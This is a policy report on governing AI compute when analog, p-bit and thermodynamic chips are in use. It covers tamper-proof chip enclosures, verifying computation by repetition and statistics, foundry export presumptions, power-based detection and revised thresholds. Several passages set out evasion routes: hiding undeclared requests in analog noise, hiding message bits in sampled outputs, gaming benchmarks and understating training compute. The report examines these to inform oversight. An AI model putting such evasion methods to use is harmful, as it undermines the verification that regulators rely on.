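A tamper-detecting enclosure protects both chips. If someone opens it, a self-destruct mechanism permanently disables the hardware, for example by igniting nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures. Batteries could keep the detectors working during shipment, and a loss of power could also trigger the mechanism.

Much of this would suit analog and p-bit systems. They already receive their weights and inputs from a digital controller, which is the obvious place for the check, and a sealed enclosure would stop an owner from swapping the controller. However, one proposed check calculates a program's maximum FLOP before it runs, which a p-bit chip's controller couldn't do without a rate for converting the chip's operations to FLOP.

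The memo also proposes encrypting a model's weights so that only approved devices can use them. A GPU can decrypt the weights inside the chip when it needs them. A crossbar has to store the unencrypted weights as conductances, because it uses the conductances to multiply. If the crossbar is made of flash or phase-change memory, the weights remain there when the power is off. Anyone who got past the enclosure could measure the conductances and recover an approximate copy of the model.

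The extra power could also be a burden. A one-watt secure processor would add almost nothing to the power use of an H100 system, but it would at least double that of a single Z1. On a server card, though, one processor could guard all 16 chips.

The flexHEG memo predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari described the framework as still in an early design stage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a related scheme, in which chips run only the workloads a verifier has approved, would take two to five years, and warns that securing it on existing hardware could be very difficult. Existing hardware is less of an obstacle for analog and thermodynamic chips, since few have been sold and manufacturers could still design the features in.

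Fitting monitoring features only to GPUs would leave a gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that an owner could build a cluster that mixes compliant chips with chips that lack the feature, which could exchange data without logging it. Unmonitored analog or p-bit accelerators could serve as the chips that lack it.

### Checking a calculation by repeating it

An inspector who doesn't fully trust the hardware can check its work by repeating part of it. In one method that Ansari describes, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training and sends the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy. The inspector picks a stretch of training, repeats it from one saved copy and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. This works only if an honest repetition gives the same or nearly the same result.

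GPUs don't always meet that condition, because they round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports a case in which the same calculation produced 0 on one type of Nvidia GPU and 0.0020 on another. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose its most probable token.

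*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that most of the variation in digital chips' results has causes an inspector can know. This weakens an argument that defenders of unconventional chips could make, that digital chips aren't fully repeatable either. Results matched to the last bit when Cankaya fixed the GPU model, the software, the number format, the way the work was divided among GPUs and the number of requests processed together. The only real randomness came from a few software routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, which are now rare. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted the exact results of four types of Nvidia GPU.

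*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reproduced training runs exactly across three types of GPU by calculating at higher precision and sharing some of the rounding decisions. The largest model tested had 117 million parameters.

In Cankaya's tests, different cards of the same model gave identical results. Analog hardware isn't this reproducible. Two crossbars loaded with the same weights have slightly different conductances, and even a single crossbar gives a slightly different result at each reading. An inspector could measure the fixed differences between crossbars but couldn't predict the random variation between readings.

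A p-bit chip driven by transistor noise also keeps no record of its random choices. Recording them all would be impractical:

269,568 p-bits × 50 million updates per second ≈ 13.5 trillion bits per second

Extropic gives the Z1's data link a speed of 25.6 billion bits per second, about 500 times too slow.

If the randomness is digital, as in the Santa Barbara machine, an inspector who knew the starting values and the timing of every exchange between FPGAs could still, in principle, repeat a run exactly. In a mixed system such as Z1T, the inspector could record what passed between the Z1 chips and the FPGA, repeat the FPGA's part exactly and check the Z1 chips' part statistically.

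### Comparing distributions of outputs

For the noisy part, an inspector can test whether the outputs occur in the right proportions. Suppose a p-bit should be 1 in 50 per cent of readings, and the inspector wants to rule out 51 per cent. After N independent readings, the observed share is typically off by 0.5/√N. The inspector sets the dividing line at 50.5 per cent and takes enough readings for that half-point gap to equal two typical errors:

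2 × 0.5/√N = 0.005, so N = 40,000

The test then gives the wrong answer about 2 per cent of the time in either case. Distinguishing 50 from 60 per cent would take 400 readings, and distinguishing 50 from 50.1 per cent would take four million. At 50 million readings per second, 40,000 readings take less than a millisecond, or 0.2 seconds in a coupled network that needs 250 rounds between independent samples.

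An inspector has to test combinations of p-bits as well as individual ones. Two p-bits without biases are each at 1 half the time whether or not they are coupled, but they match in 88 per cent of samples with a coupling of 1 and in 50 per cent if they are uncoupled. If each test had a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, testing every coupling on a Z1 would produce over 40,000 false alarms on a compliant chip, so each test would need a stricter threshold for raising an alarm and more samples.

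Karvonen and colleagues describe similar tests for language models. One compares a large set of a provider's answers with a set from a trusted copy of the model. Another ranks each of the provider's answers among about 100 from the trusted copy. If the provider is running the same model, each answer is equally likely to land at any rank.

Software normally picks each token with pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed. Having the provider and the inspector use the same seed leaves much less room for cheating. In tests, over 98 per cent of their tokens then matched, and 300 tokens were enough to reveal that a provider had compressed the model to 4 bits.

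An analog system could use this method, because a digital processor would still pick the tokens. But analog noise can limit a chip to 3 or 4 effective bits, so the errors in an honest run might be as large as the effect of the compression. Karvonen and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with GPUs. When they accepted results from two GPU types as honest, a small change in one model's settings became harder to detect. In Extropic's design for Z1T, however, the Z1 itself picks the next token using physical noise, so there is no seed to share.

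Passing a statistical test shows that the outputs could have come from the declared model, but not that the chip did the declared calculation or that it did nothing else. Cankaya worries that owners could slip undeclared requests in with the declared ones. On a GPU, the extra requests often change the rounding of the declared answers, so an exact comparison can expose them, though this works less well with long texts. Analog noise would hide such small changes.

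An owner could also use randomness to send hidden messages. The owner could hide one bit in each output by drawing samples until the last binary digit had the desired value, which takes two draws on average. Each published output would still look like a normal sample.

Training is harder to check than inference. Two analog runs of the same training procedure from the same saved weights would end with slightly different weights, so the inspector would have to accept a range of results. Finding that range would mean repeating the same segment of training many times, and a dishonest developer could still alter the model while keeping its weights within the range.

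### What GPUs have today

Few of these features are in use even on GPUs. The closest to a working system is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia first presented in 2025 as optional software for managing data centres. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use the software so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US export officials. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from communication delays.

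The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, while Nvidia's cloud service alone has hundreds of thousands. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that the company had deployed the tool against smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

Fleet Intelligence does much less than the proposed mechanisms. Nvidia says the software runs on the server, collects data about the machine and can't change its settings. It can also verify signed evidence that a GPU is genuine and its firmware unaltered, but only on the two newest GPU generations, which exclude the H100. It doesn't enforce a licence or certify how much training a GPU has done.

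Wider tracking may be more feasible than the industry has suggested. In March 2026 the chipmakers' trade association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

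A server with analog or p-bit chips could run similar tracking software now, because its main processor would be an ordinary digital one. The software would show where the server was, but to prove which accelerators were inside, it would need a key in each of them. Extropic's descriptions of the Z1 don't mention such a key.

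## Could such chips be made and run without being noticed?

Tracking software helps only with chips that somebody has sold openly and agreed to track. Regulators can also monitor the factories that make chips and the electricity that chips use, neither of which requires anything inside the chip. Unusual chips would weaken both methods, but probably factory monitoring more, because some of these chips don't need the advanced factories that regulators watch.

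### What a foundry must presume

Companies have already hidden large orders of ordinary AI chips. In 2023 and 2024, Huawei obtained millions of restricted logic dies from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as its own products. The House Select Committee on China (2026) valued the wafers at roughly $500 million. The diversion became known after the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made part inside Huawei's Ascend processors in October 2024.

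The US Commerce Department responded in January 2025 with a rule for foundries and for the companies that package and test their chips. If a logic chip comes from a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or has non-planar transistors, a foundry that exports it must presume that it is a data-centre AI chip restricted under entry 3A090.a. The foundry can overcome the presumption in one of three ways, which the eCFR sets out:

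- An approved or authorised designer supplies a datasheet or similar statement showing that the chip is below the speed limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company attests to the same thing.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. An H100 has 80 billion transistors.

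The triggers depend on how a chip is made rather than how fast it runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that designers may lie about a chip's speed and that the foundry may be unable to check, because its contract may forbid it to analyse the design file and performance can be hard to work out even from the file. But a foundry always knows which process it used, and it can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the density that the process allows. The count covers the whole packaged chip, because a customer could otherwise order small dies and have another company combine them.

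이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that in November 2026 the department closed the transistor-count routes to any designer that is based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips just below the limit through fronts in South-East Asia. Chinese-owned companies can't become approved designers, so a foundry can't overcome the presumption for them and would need a licence.

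Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates these changes to 19 November. They also removed doubt about whether the presumption still applied. The presumption had relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion rule, which the Trump administration had stopped enforcing, and in August the House Select Committee on China warned that foundries might take the lack of enforcement as permission to ignore the presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the Diffusion rule, including the worldwide requirement, which was still in the regulations, but keeps the presumption.

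### Which chips would trigger it

The presumption that a chip is restricted is easier to apply to unusual chips than the speed limits are, because nobody has to decide whether a p-bit's coupling update counts as a multiply-accumulate. IBM made its phase-change language chip with a 14-nanometre process, and TetraMem's MLX300 uses a 12-nanometre one. A foundry exporting either chip would have to start by presuming it was a restricted AI chip, even though neither could replace a GPU.

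The second stage, counting transistors, works less well for these chips. Foundries' 16-nanometre processes fit roughly 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, so even the largest die that factories normally make would have only about 25 billion, which is under the transistor limit. A foundry could therefore clear any single-die analog chip made this way, as long as its designer was not in one of the excluded countries. That includes the 120-crossbar chip in the earlier export example, which would still need a licence for China because its TPP of about 5,000 exceeds the legal TPP limit. The transistor limit is based on the assumption that a fast chip needs tens of billions of transistors, which is true of GPUs but not of crossbars, because a crossbar can do a multiplication with a few memory cells.

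A start-up may not need to be on the approved list. The 33 designers on the original list include IBM, Micron and Microsoft, which have all worked on analog hardware, but not Extropic, Normal Computing or EnCharge. Designers based in Taiwan and certain allied countries can also count as authorised if they give the foundry information to pass on to the government. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) moved the end of this arrangement from April to 31 December 2026, after which these designers must also apply for approval. A start-up with a small chip can rely on the transistor count instead, provided it is outside the excluded countries.

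Chips made on older processes with planar transistors never trigger the presumption. The Peking University solver and the 28-nanometre accelerator cited in *IMC-CLINIC* are in this group, and Extropic's chips probably are too. Extropic (2026) says its chips use orders of magnitude fewer transistors than digital processors and can be made on "mature process nodes", which usually means 28 nanometres or older. Extropic has also had versions of its X0 prototype made and tested at two factories. If the Z1 has planar transistors, it falls outside 3A090 on every count in the earlier table of ratings.

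Analog crossbars and p-bits gain less from small transistors than digital logic does. Shrinking a memory cell doesn't make its conductance more accurate, and a p-bit needs a usable amount of noise rather than the fastest possible switch. The IBM–Micron design adds another difficulty because it stores its weights in 3D flash, which is made in memory factories, while the presumption covers logic chips. China also has a large flash manufacturer of its own, YMTC.

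Somebody who wanted to make such chips quietly could order them from a commercial foundry that also makes parts for cars and washing machines. The order might be smaller than a single factory batch, which is commonly 25 wafers. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 430 chips the size of a Z1, so Extropic's planned cluster of 3,710 chips would need about nine wafers, before allowing for defects.

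But that cluster would be a poor substitute for a large GPU cluster. At the conversion rate implied by Z1T, it takes about 300 Z1s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100:

10,000 H100s ≈ 2.9 million Z1s ≈ 6,800 wafers

The H100s would need about 160 wafers, again ignoring defects. A large factory may process tens of thousands of wafers a month, so it could fit in the bigger order, but its managers would know about it. They might not recognise the product as AI hardware, since few people could tell from a design file what a grid of p-bits was for.

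The buyer would also need ordinary digital parts: FPGAs for Z1T, converters for analog chips, and memory and processors for attention. If unusual chips did nine-tenths of the work of a 10,000-GPU cluster, the buyer would still need about 1,000 GPUs or their equivalent. Export officials could look for those purchases, although 1,000 GPUs are easier to smuggle than 10,000. If FPGAs or processors from older factories were enough, the purchases would be even harder to detect.

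### China's prospects

Useful AI chips from older factories would matter most to China, because the United States has blocked its access to the best chipmaking machines. *Controlling Light*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that some Chinese economists hoped in 2023 that photonic chips, which process information with light, would get around this restriction. One of them, Chen Wenling, used the phrase "change lanes and overtake". The president of Sintone, a Beijing company that planned a photonic production line, said China could make such chips without extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

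Photonic chips don't need extreme-ultraviolet machines. The channels that carry light on them are hundreds of nanometres wide because of the light's wavelength, so printing finer patterns brings little benefit. But most electronic chips don't need these machines either, so this is little evidence that China could build a complete photonic system that does useful AI work without other parts it struggles to make.

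The examples from that period differ in how advanced a manufacturing process they used. Researchers at Tsinghua University built a chip called ACCEL, reportedly at SMIC, China's leading foundry, with a decades-old 180-nanometre process. They claimed it was 3,000 times as fast as a leading GPU and four million times as energy-efficient, but only for certain computer-vision tasks. Lightelligence, an American company with some Chinese funding, said in 2020 that photonics would let 28-nanometre electronics do the work of 7-nanometre electronics. Its American competitor Lightmatter reportedly used a 90-nanometre process for its photonics but a 12-nanometre process for the supporting electronics. Under today's rules, the foundry presumption would apply to Lightmatter's electronics but not to its photonics.

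CSIS concluded that light-based processors were too specialised to replace electronic ones soon and that optical computing was possibly decades away. It still warned that the export controls might push China towards technologies that would make the controls less useful.

Three years later, that warning looks reasonable and the Chinese optimism looks premature. Anatrix's AX100 shows that a Chinese start-up can put a university design on a single chip, but the chip reached tape-out only in October, and Anatrix has reported training tests only on very small models. There appear to be no public reports of a Chinese analog or photonic chip in mass production for large language models. Chinese developers can also buy digital accelerators from companies such as Huawei. A new kind of chip and its software would have to beat those before anyone used it for serious training.

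If one did, the US would have few ways to stop it at the factory. The foundry presumption relies on companies such as TSMC and Samsung wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, so it has little practical effect on SMIC when SMIC supplies a Chinese customer. The controls on chipmaking equipment mainly aim to keep China from making logic chips finer than 16/14 nanometres, and a 28- or 40-nanometre chip also falls outside that limit.

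### Public money

The US government is paying to develop these chips at home. On 29 July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent with seven companies for a total of $874 million, including up to $75 million for Extropic. Extropic plans to use the money to run its first Z1 clusters, test them on generative-AI benchmarks and design a successor, Z1.5, for an American foundry. Its chief executive, Guillaume Verdon, said that using older manufacturing processes was an advantage because the company could build chips in America "without waiting in line for anyone else's capacity".

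The letter is not binding, and Extropic says the money depends on a final agreement and on reaching project milestones. *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, published by NIST, the department's standards agency, names only one condition, which is that the government will receive a minority stake in each company. Neither announcement mentions chip identifiers, usage reports, customer checks or any other condition related to AI governance. The final agreement could contain such terms, but nobody has published a final agreement.

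The omission is notable because the same department writes the export controls. One of the other six companies, OBSIDIA Semiconductors, could receive up to $34 million to develop ways to identify counterfeit and malicious components and trace parts through the supply chain, but the announcement does not connect this work with Extropic's.

Britain has done much the same on a smaller scale. In March 2026 ARIA said it had added £50 million to its Scaling Compute programme to launch a Scaling Inference Lab, where start-ups such as Normal Computing can test new AI hardware. These companies currently depend on large cloud providers for access to computing systems. ARIA says the lab will favour rapid iteration and open collaboration, and its announcement contains no governance conditions either. Normal has also raised $50 million from investors led by Samsung's venture fund, bringing its total to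 more than $85 million.

These sums are tiny compared with spending on GPUs, but because of them two governments know who is developing the hardware and will see how well it works. They could not count on that with a Chinese project.

### What a power meter would still show

Once the chips are running, electricity use is the hardest thing to hide. Sastry and colleagues counted the power demand of large AI clusters among the reasons regulators could find them. Makers of analog, p-bit and thermodynamic chips advertise energy savings of a hundredfold or more, but these savings apply only to the work the new chips take over, so they may not lower a cluster's total power demand enough to hide it.

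Suppose a site's computers draw 946 megawatts, about as much as those at the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. New chips take over the work that used 90 per cent of the energy, and they do it with a hundredth as much. The other 10 per cent stays on digital hardware:

0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 100 = 0.109

946 megawatts × 0.109 ≈ 103 megawatts

The whole site becomes about nine times as efficient, not a hundred times. Its power draw would fall to 9.5 megawatts only if the new chips did all of its computing. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

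| Share of energy use taken over | New chips 10 times as efficient | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 520 MW | 478 MW | 473 MW |
| 90% | 180 MW | 103 MW | 95 MW |
| 99% | 103 MW | 19 MW | 10 MW |

Past a certain point, making the chips more efficient saves little extra power. When the share is 90 per cent, making them 1,000 times as efficient instead of 100 times saves only 8 megawatts, while raising the share to 99 per cent saves 84.

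A 90 per cent share would be hard to reach. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so the eight in a standard system account for 5.6 of its 10.2 kilowatts. The rest goes to ordinary processors, memory, networking, fans and power conversion. If the GPUs used no electricity and nothing else changed, the 946-megawatt site would still draw about 430 megawatts. The true figure would be lower because cooler chips need less fan power, but designers would have to rebuild the whole system to get near 103 megawatts. Extropic estimates that the FPGA beside the Z1 chips uses 97 per cent of the energy for its small language model.

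Even at 103 megawatts, the site would be easy to notice because it would draw more power than the largest clusters of 2024 did. A leading developer would probably still use 946 megawatts and do nine times as much computation.

Smaller projects are more worrying. The 10,000 H100s in the first worked example draw nearly 13 megawatts while they train a model just above the European threshold. Cutting that by the same factor gives 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes use. Many ordinary factories draw more, so nobody would find such a site by looking for unusual power demand. However, someone with about 1,100 H100s could already train the same model on 1.4 megawatts by taking 14 months instead of 47 days. Unusual chips would remove that delay, if they could train such a model at all.

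Inspectors can also use a known site's power use to estimate roughly how much computing it could have done. Such chips would make this estimate less reliable, and would affect it more than detection, because it depends on the hardware's efficiency. An inspector who saw a 103-megawatt site and assumed that it ran on GPUs would underestimate its work ninefold. To correct the error, the inspector would need to know which chips were inside and how much of the work they did, and the owner would be the main source for both.

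A developer could rent a site instead of building one. The November 2026 rule is meant to limit this for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H100s). Linked data centres count together. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres, foundries and exporters to check who owns their customers. But the TPP total includes only chips that the export rules classify as advanced, so a data centre that rented out planar p-bit chips could probably leave them out, however many it had.

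### Compared with ordinary progress

Improvements in digital hardware and software regularly produce energy savings as large as ninefold. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 312 trillion FLOP/s at up to 400 watts. The H100, from 2022, does about 990 trillion at up to 700 watts, or 1.8 times as much work per watt. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute halves every nine months, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports, it falls about 2.5-fold each year. Together, the two trends cut the energy needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

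At that rate, ordinary progress matches a ninefold saving in a little under two years and a hundredfold saving in a little under four. This comparison is rough because it extrapolates from one step between GPU generations and an estimate from before 2025. The two kinds of progress can also combine, since a better training method for transformers would help an analog chip that runs them. It would do less for a p-bit chip that needs its own kind of model. Digital progress also shrinks the new chips' advantage while they are in development. If GPUs kept improving at the same pace, a chip 100 times as efficient as today's GPUs would be only about 30 times as efficient as those on sale four years later.

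If we consider only electricity use, unusual chips would give regulators a problem that ordinary progress in chips will cause anyway, but a few years sooner.

Analog chips could change who can make AI hardware, which more efficient GPUs have not done. Each new GPU still comes from one of a few advanced factories, usually through a company that export officials know well. Many more factories could supply AI hardware if an analog chip made in a 28-nanometre factory came close to a GPU in cost and energy use on work that matters, even without beating it. The measured results in earlier sections make this plausible for some inference, but not for frontier training.

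## How the rules could be adapted

Regulators could keep measuring chips and training runs but in a different unit, or they could rely less on hardware and regulate developers and finished models. The United States has already replaced its measure of computer performance once, and it controls quantum computers larger than any yet built, which provides some evidence of how such changes work out.

### Counting from the model's design

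The easiest change would be to base every training threshold on the European Commission's architecture-based method. That would settle whether the thresholds cover a transformer trained on analog crossbars. The EU would need only new guidance to make this change.

Developers could understate their training compute if the rules let them use the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × tokens, which assumes that a model uses each parameter once per token. ALBERT, the language model that IBM ran on a phase-change chip, uses the same weights in all 12 of its layers, so it does roughly twelve times as much arithmetic as the formula gives. A developer that trained a large model of this type with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could enter only the distinct parameters in the formula and report 10^24. Counting every use of a weight, as the Commission's full method does, would prevent this.

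Energy-based models would need a formula of their own, such as:

training compute = 2 × p-bit updates × neighbours per p-bit

The number of updates would come from the developer's logs. The factor of 2 comes from counting a coupling update like a multiply-accumulate, which is only a convention, and the total would be a poor measure of what the model could do. The total would still work as a first filter if developers of weak models could challenge the result. The EU allows such challenges, but California's definition of a frontier model does not.

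### Rating chips on a reference task

Export officials could measure how fast a chip does a standard job. They can't start from a model's design, because they have to classify the chip before anyone trains a model on it. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) proposed tests of this kind for brain-inspired hardware. One test of complete systems is to identify whether a sound recording comes from an airport, a bus, a park or a busy street.

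The rules suit researchers whose chips can't all run the same program. Entrants may use any model, and there is no minimum accuracy, although the leaderboard groups entries by accuracy. They may also submit one run tuned for speed and another tuned for low energy use, provided they report both speed and energy use for each run.

Benchmark designers normally assume that manufacturers want high scores, but a company trying to avoid an export licence would want a low one. It could submit only the energy-saving run, supply slow software and improve it after the sale, or choose a task that leaves most of the chip idle. Extropic's comparison of token speeds left most of the H100 idle, so a rating based on that test would put the H100 below the Z1.

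Operation counts also depend on the unit of work being measured. In a spoken-word test, Yik and colleagues found that a spiking network needed 365,000 additions each time it ran, compared with 7.85 million multiply-accumulates for a conventional network. But the spiking network ran 200 times for each one-second recording, while the conventional one ran once, so the spiking network did about nine times as many operations per recording. The researchers have not yet defined their operation counts for analog hardware.

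Officials could prevent most of this gaming by running the tests themselves, setting a minimum quality and using the highest score from any setting. Requiring every chip to run the same model would exclude p-bit chips, which can't run an ordinary transformer. A fairer test would fix the training text and the target loss but allow any model. For example, officials could time how long the hardware takes to train a model to a loss of 3.4, the level of GPT-2 small. No Z1T model has reached that level, so the Z1 would have no rating for now. But officials would need working hardware to run these tests, whereas they can calculate TPP from a datasheet.

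Kashif and colleagues suggest that makers of accelerators for small devices publish the energy each chip uses to produce one output on a standard benchmark. An inspector who knew a site's power use could then estimate how much output it could produce, though the figure would not show how much hardware anyone owned. Kashif and colleagues report that, on a three-billion-parameter model, NorthPole produces 42 tokens per second for each watt and an H100 produces 0.58. A megawatt of chip power would therefore yield about 42 million tokens per second on NorthPole chips and 580,000 on H100s.

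Those figures also show how easily a manufacturer could distort the measure, since the H100 was handling only one request at a time. A manufacturer could also leave out part of the work, as Extropic's energy comparison did with the final readout. Yik and colleagues guard against this by requiring entrants to include data preparation and the processing of results in their measurements. Delay per token is a worse measure of scale, because a company could use ten times as many chips to serve ten times as many users without changing the delay.

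### Measuring information

*Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) proposes a unit that would not depend on the type of arithmetic. It treats a calculation as a communication channel and measures its mutual information, or how much the output reveals about the inputs. Multiplying the maximum mutual information per operation by the number of operations per second gives a speed in bits per second. Noise lowers the result automatically. For ordinary digital chips the unit roughly matches TPP, so an H100 would rate about 1.6 × 10^16 bits per second.

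The method is worked out only for digital chips without randomness. Applied to p-bits, it gives a higher score to a less useful setting. When two p-bits have a coupling of 1, each update matches the neighbour 88 per cent of the time and carries about 0.47 bits of information about it. With a coupling of 5, each update carries almost a full bit, but a network with couplings that strong gets stuck.

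Regulators would still have to decide what counts as one operation, the same question that makes TPP hard to apply. If each p-bit update counts as one operation, and outputs a single bit, the Z1's rating is at most 1.3 × 10^13 bits per second, about 1,200 times less than the H100's. But the H100's figure counts every multiply-accumulate separately. Counting each of a p-bit's 16 coupling updates separately, with 4-bit weights, would raise the Z1's rating up to 80-fold.

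### How the United States changed its unit

From 1991 the United States rated computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines while buyers could link several together. Exports to countries of concern needed a licence above 28,000 MTOPS, but GAO found that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from uncontrolled computers. Government and industry experts agreed that the measure was "outdated and invalid".

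The Commerce and Defense Departments disagreed with GAO's recommendations, and GAO suggested that Congress require officials to convene an expert panel. According to GAO, the departments studied a few replacement measures and then planned no further action.

The replacement, adjusted peak performance, took effect in April 2006. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave two main reasons for the change. The old formula counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors did in large amounts for sound and video. Counting it could make a machine appear twice as capable at scientific work. The old formula also underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and mattered more for national security.

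The new formula counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. A vector machine capable of a trillion such operations per second therefore scores 0.9, above the original limit of 0.75, while a non-vector machine of the same speed scores 0.3.

These weights are a useful precedent because they let one rule cover different kinds of hardware. A regulator could give p-bit chips a weight too, perhaps starting from the 128 coupling updates that Z1T needs for one multiply-accumulate. However, officials based the 2006 weights on benchmarks and on real machines' performance in a range of applications, and nobody has comparable data for p-bits.

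The change took more than five years from the auditors' report. People had proposed alternatives since 1999, including counting processors, but the Bureau of Industry and Security considered them hard to define or too dependent on manufacturers' confidential data. After a review in 2004, American officials proposed the new limit to the Wassenaar countries in April 2005 and won agreement that December. The formal process took only a year, but GAO found that the President's report to Congress on the change did not fully meet the legal requirements. The bureau corrected four errors in the rule after eight days, and *Additional Corrections to the Rule That Implemented the New Formula* (2007) fixed more errors 14 months after the rule took effect.

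The new unit left out calculations with short numbers, which AI now depends on, so a chip that works only with 8-bit numbers would score zero. The unit remains in the regulations, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* shows. The government introduced TPP for AI chips in 2022. At first it used the longer of a calculation's inputs and outputs to set the bit length, but it soon switched to inputs alone, as Hawkins and Vuduc describe. A country acting alone can evidently correct a unit much faster than a group of 40 can, although other suppliers may not follow.

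### A separate rule for p-bits

Governments could also write a rule for one specific kind of hardware. The US entry for neural and optical computers, which was already in the 2008 edition of *Category 4*, is an example. Under it, regulators don't have to choose a unit of measurement, but it treats a laboratory demonstration the same as a supercomputer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) deleted the entry for neural network integrated circuits from 3A001 because 3A090 now covers AI chips. Officials therefore have fewer such entries to use than the earlier discussion of export rules suggested.

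The same 2024 rule introduced a more precise model, for quantum computers. It combines the number of working, connected qubits with the error rate of a basic two-qubit operation:

| Working qubits | Controlled if the error rate is no higher than |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

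The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the number of qubits reflects engineering progress and the error rate reflects the quality of the qubits. A small machine with very accurate qubits may be easier to enlarge than a bigger, less accurate one. Large machines can tolerate more errors because they have spare qubits to correct them.

A p-bit rule could combine the number of p-bits, their update rate and the number of neighbours each one has. Multiplying the three gives coupling updates per second, with no need to convert them to FLOP or choose a bit length:

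| System | P-bits | Neighbours | Coupling updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 6000 Ada GPU simulating the Santa Barbara network | 1 million | Up to 6 | 3 × 10^11 |
| Santa Barbara's FPGA machine | 1 million | Up to 6 | 6 × 10^12 |
| One Extropic Z1 | 269,568 | 16 | 2.2 × 10^14 |
| Extropic's planned cluster | 1 billion | 16 | 8 × 10^17 |

A limit of 10^14 would cover a single Z1, even if only half of its p-bits updated at once, but not the Santa Barbara machine. As the table shows, GPUs and FPGAs can also act as p-bits, so the definition would have to exclude general-purpose processors, which 3A090 already rates. The rule would need to apply to cards and servers as well as single chips. Otherwise, manufacturers could divide a product into smaller pieces, which is how buyers defeated the old computer controls.

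Choosing the limit is harder. Researchers can estimate how many qubits a quantum computer would need for a particular dangerous task. *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing?* (Nguyen, 2025) cites an estimate of 20 million for breaking modern encryption in eight hours. But nobody can say how many p-bits it would take to train a dangerous AI model, or whether any number would be enough.

Experts criticized even the quantum limits because governments had published no scientific reasons for the numbers. According to Nguyen, eleven governments adopted almost identical figures between May 2023 and October 2024 after confidential talks. The largest quantum processor at the time had 1,121 qubits, so the top step covered machines nobody had built. American officials later explained the figures of 34 and 2,000 in their rule, but not the choice of each step. A p-bit limit would be open to the same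 criticism unless officials published the tests behind it.

### Regulating the developer or the model

A law could cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on developing general-purpose AI, whatever hardware it uses. New York's heaviest duties already depend on revenue, but they apply only to developers that have also trained a model above the compute threshold, so a company that used only p-bits might be exempt. Removing the compute condition would bring such a company under those duties if its revenue were high enough.

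A developer's annual spending is a better test than the cost of a single model, because cheaper hardware can bring that cost below any limit. Renting the 10,000 H100s in the first worked example for 47 days would cost about $23 million at $2 an hour each. That model would have been far below the $100 million limit in New York's original bill even without new chips. A leading developer that cut its costs tenfold would probably spend the savings on more research and larger models, so its annual spending would fall by much less than that.

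A spending test would miss a small company that achieved a breakthrough on cheap hardware, which unusual chips make more likely. It would also burden large companies whose models are harmless. Tests of what a model can do address both problems. The EU's AI Act and President Trump's order of June 2026 already allow for such tests.

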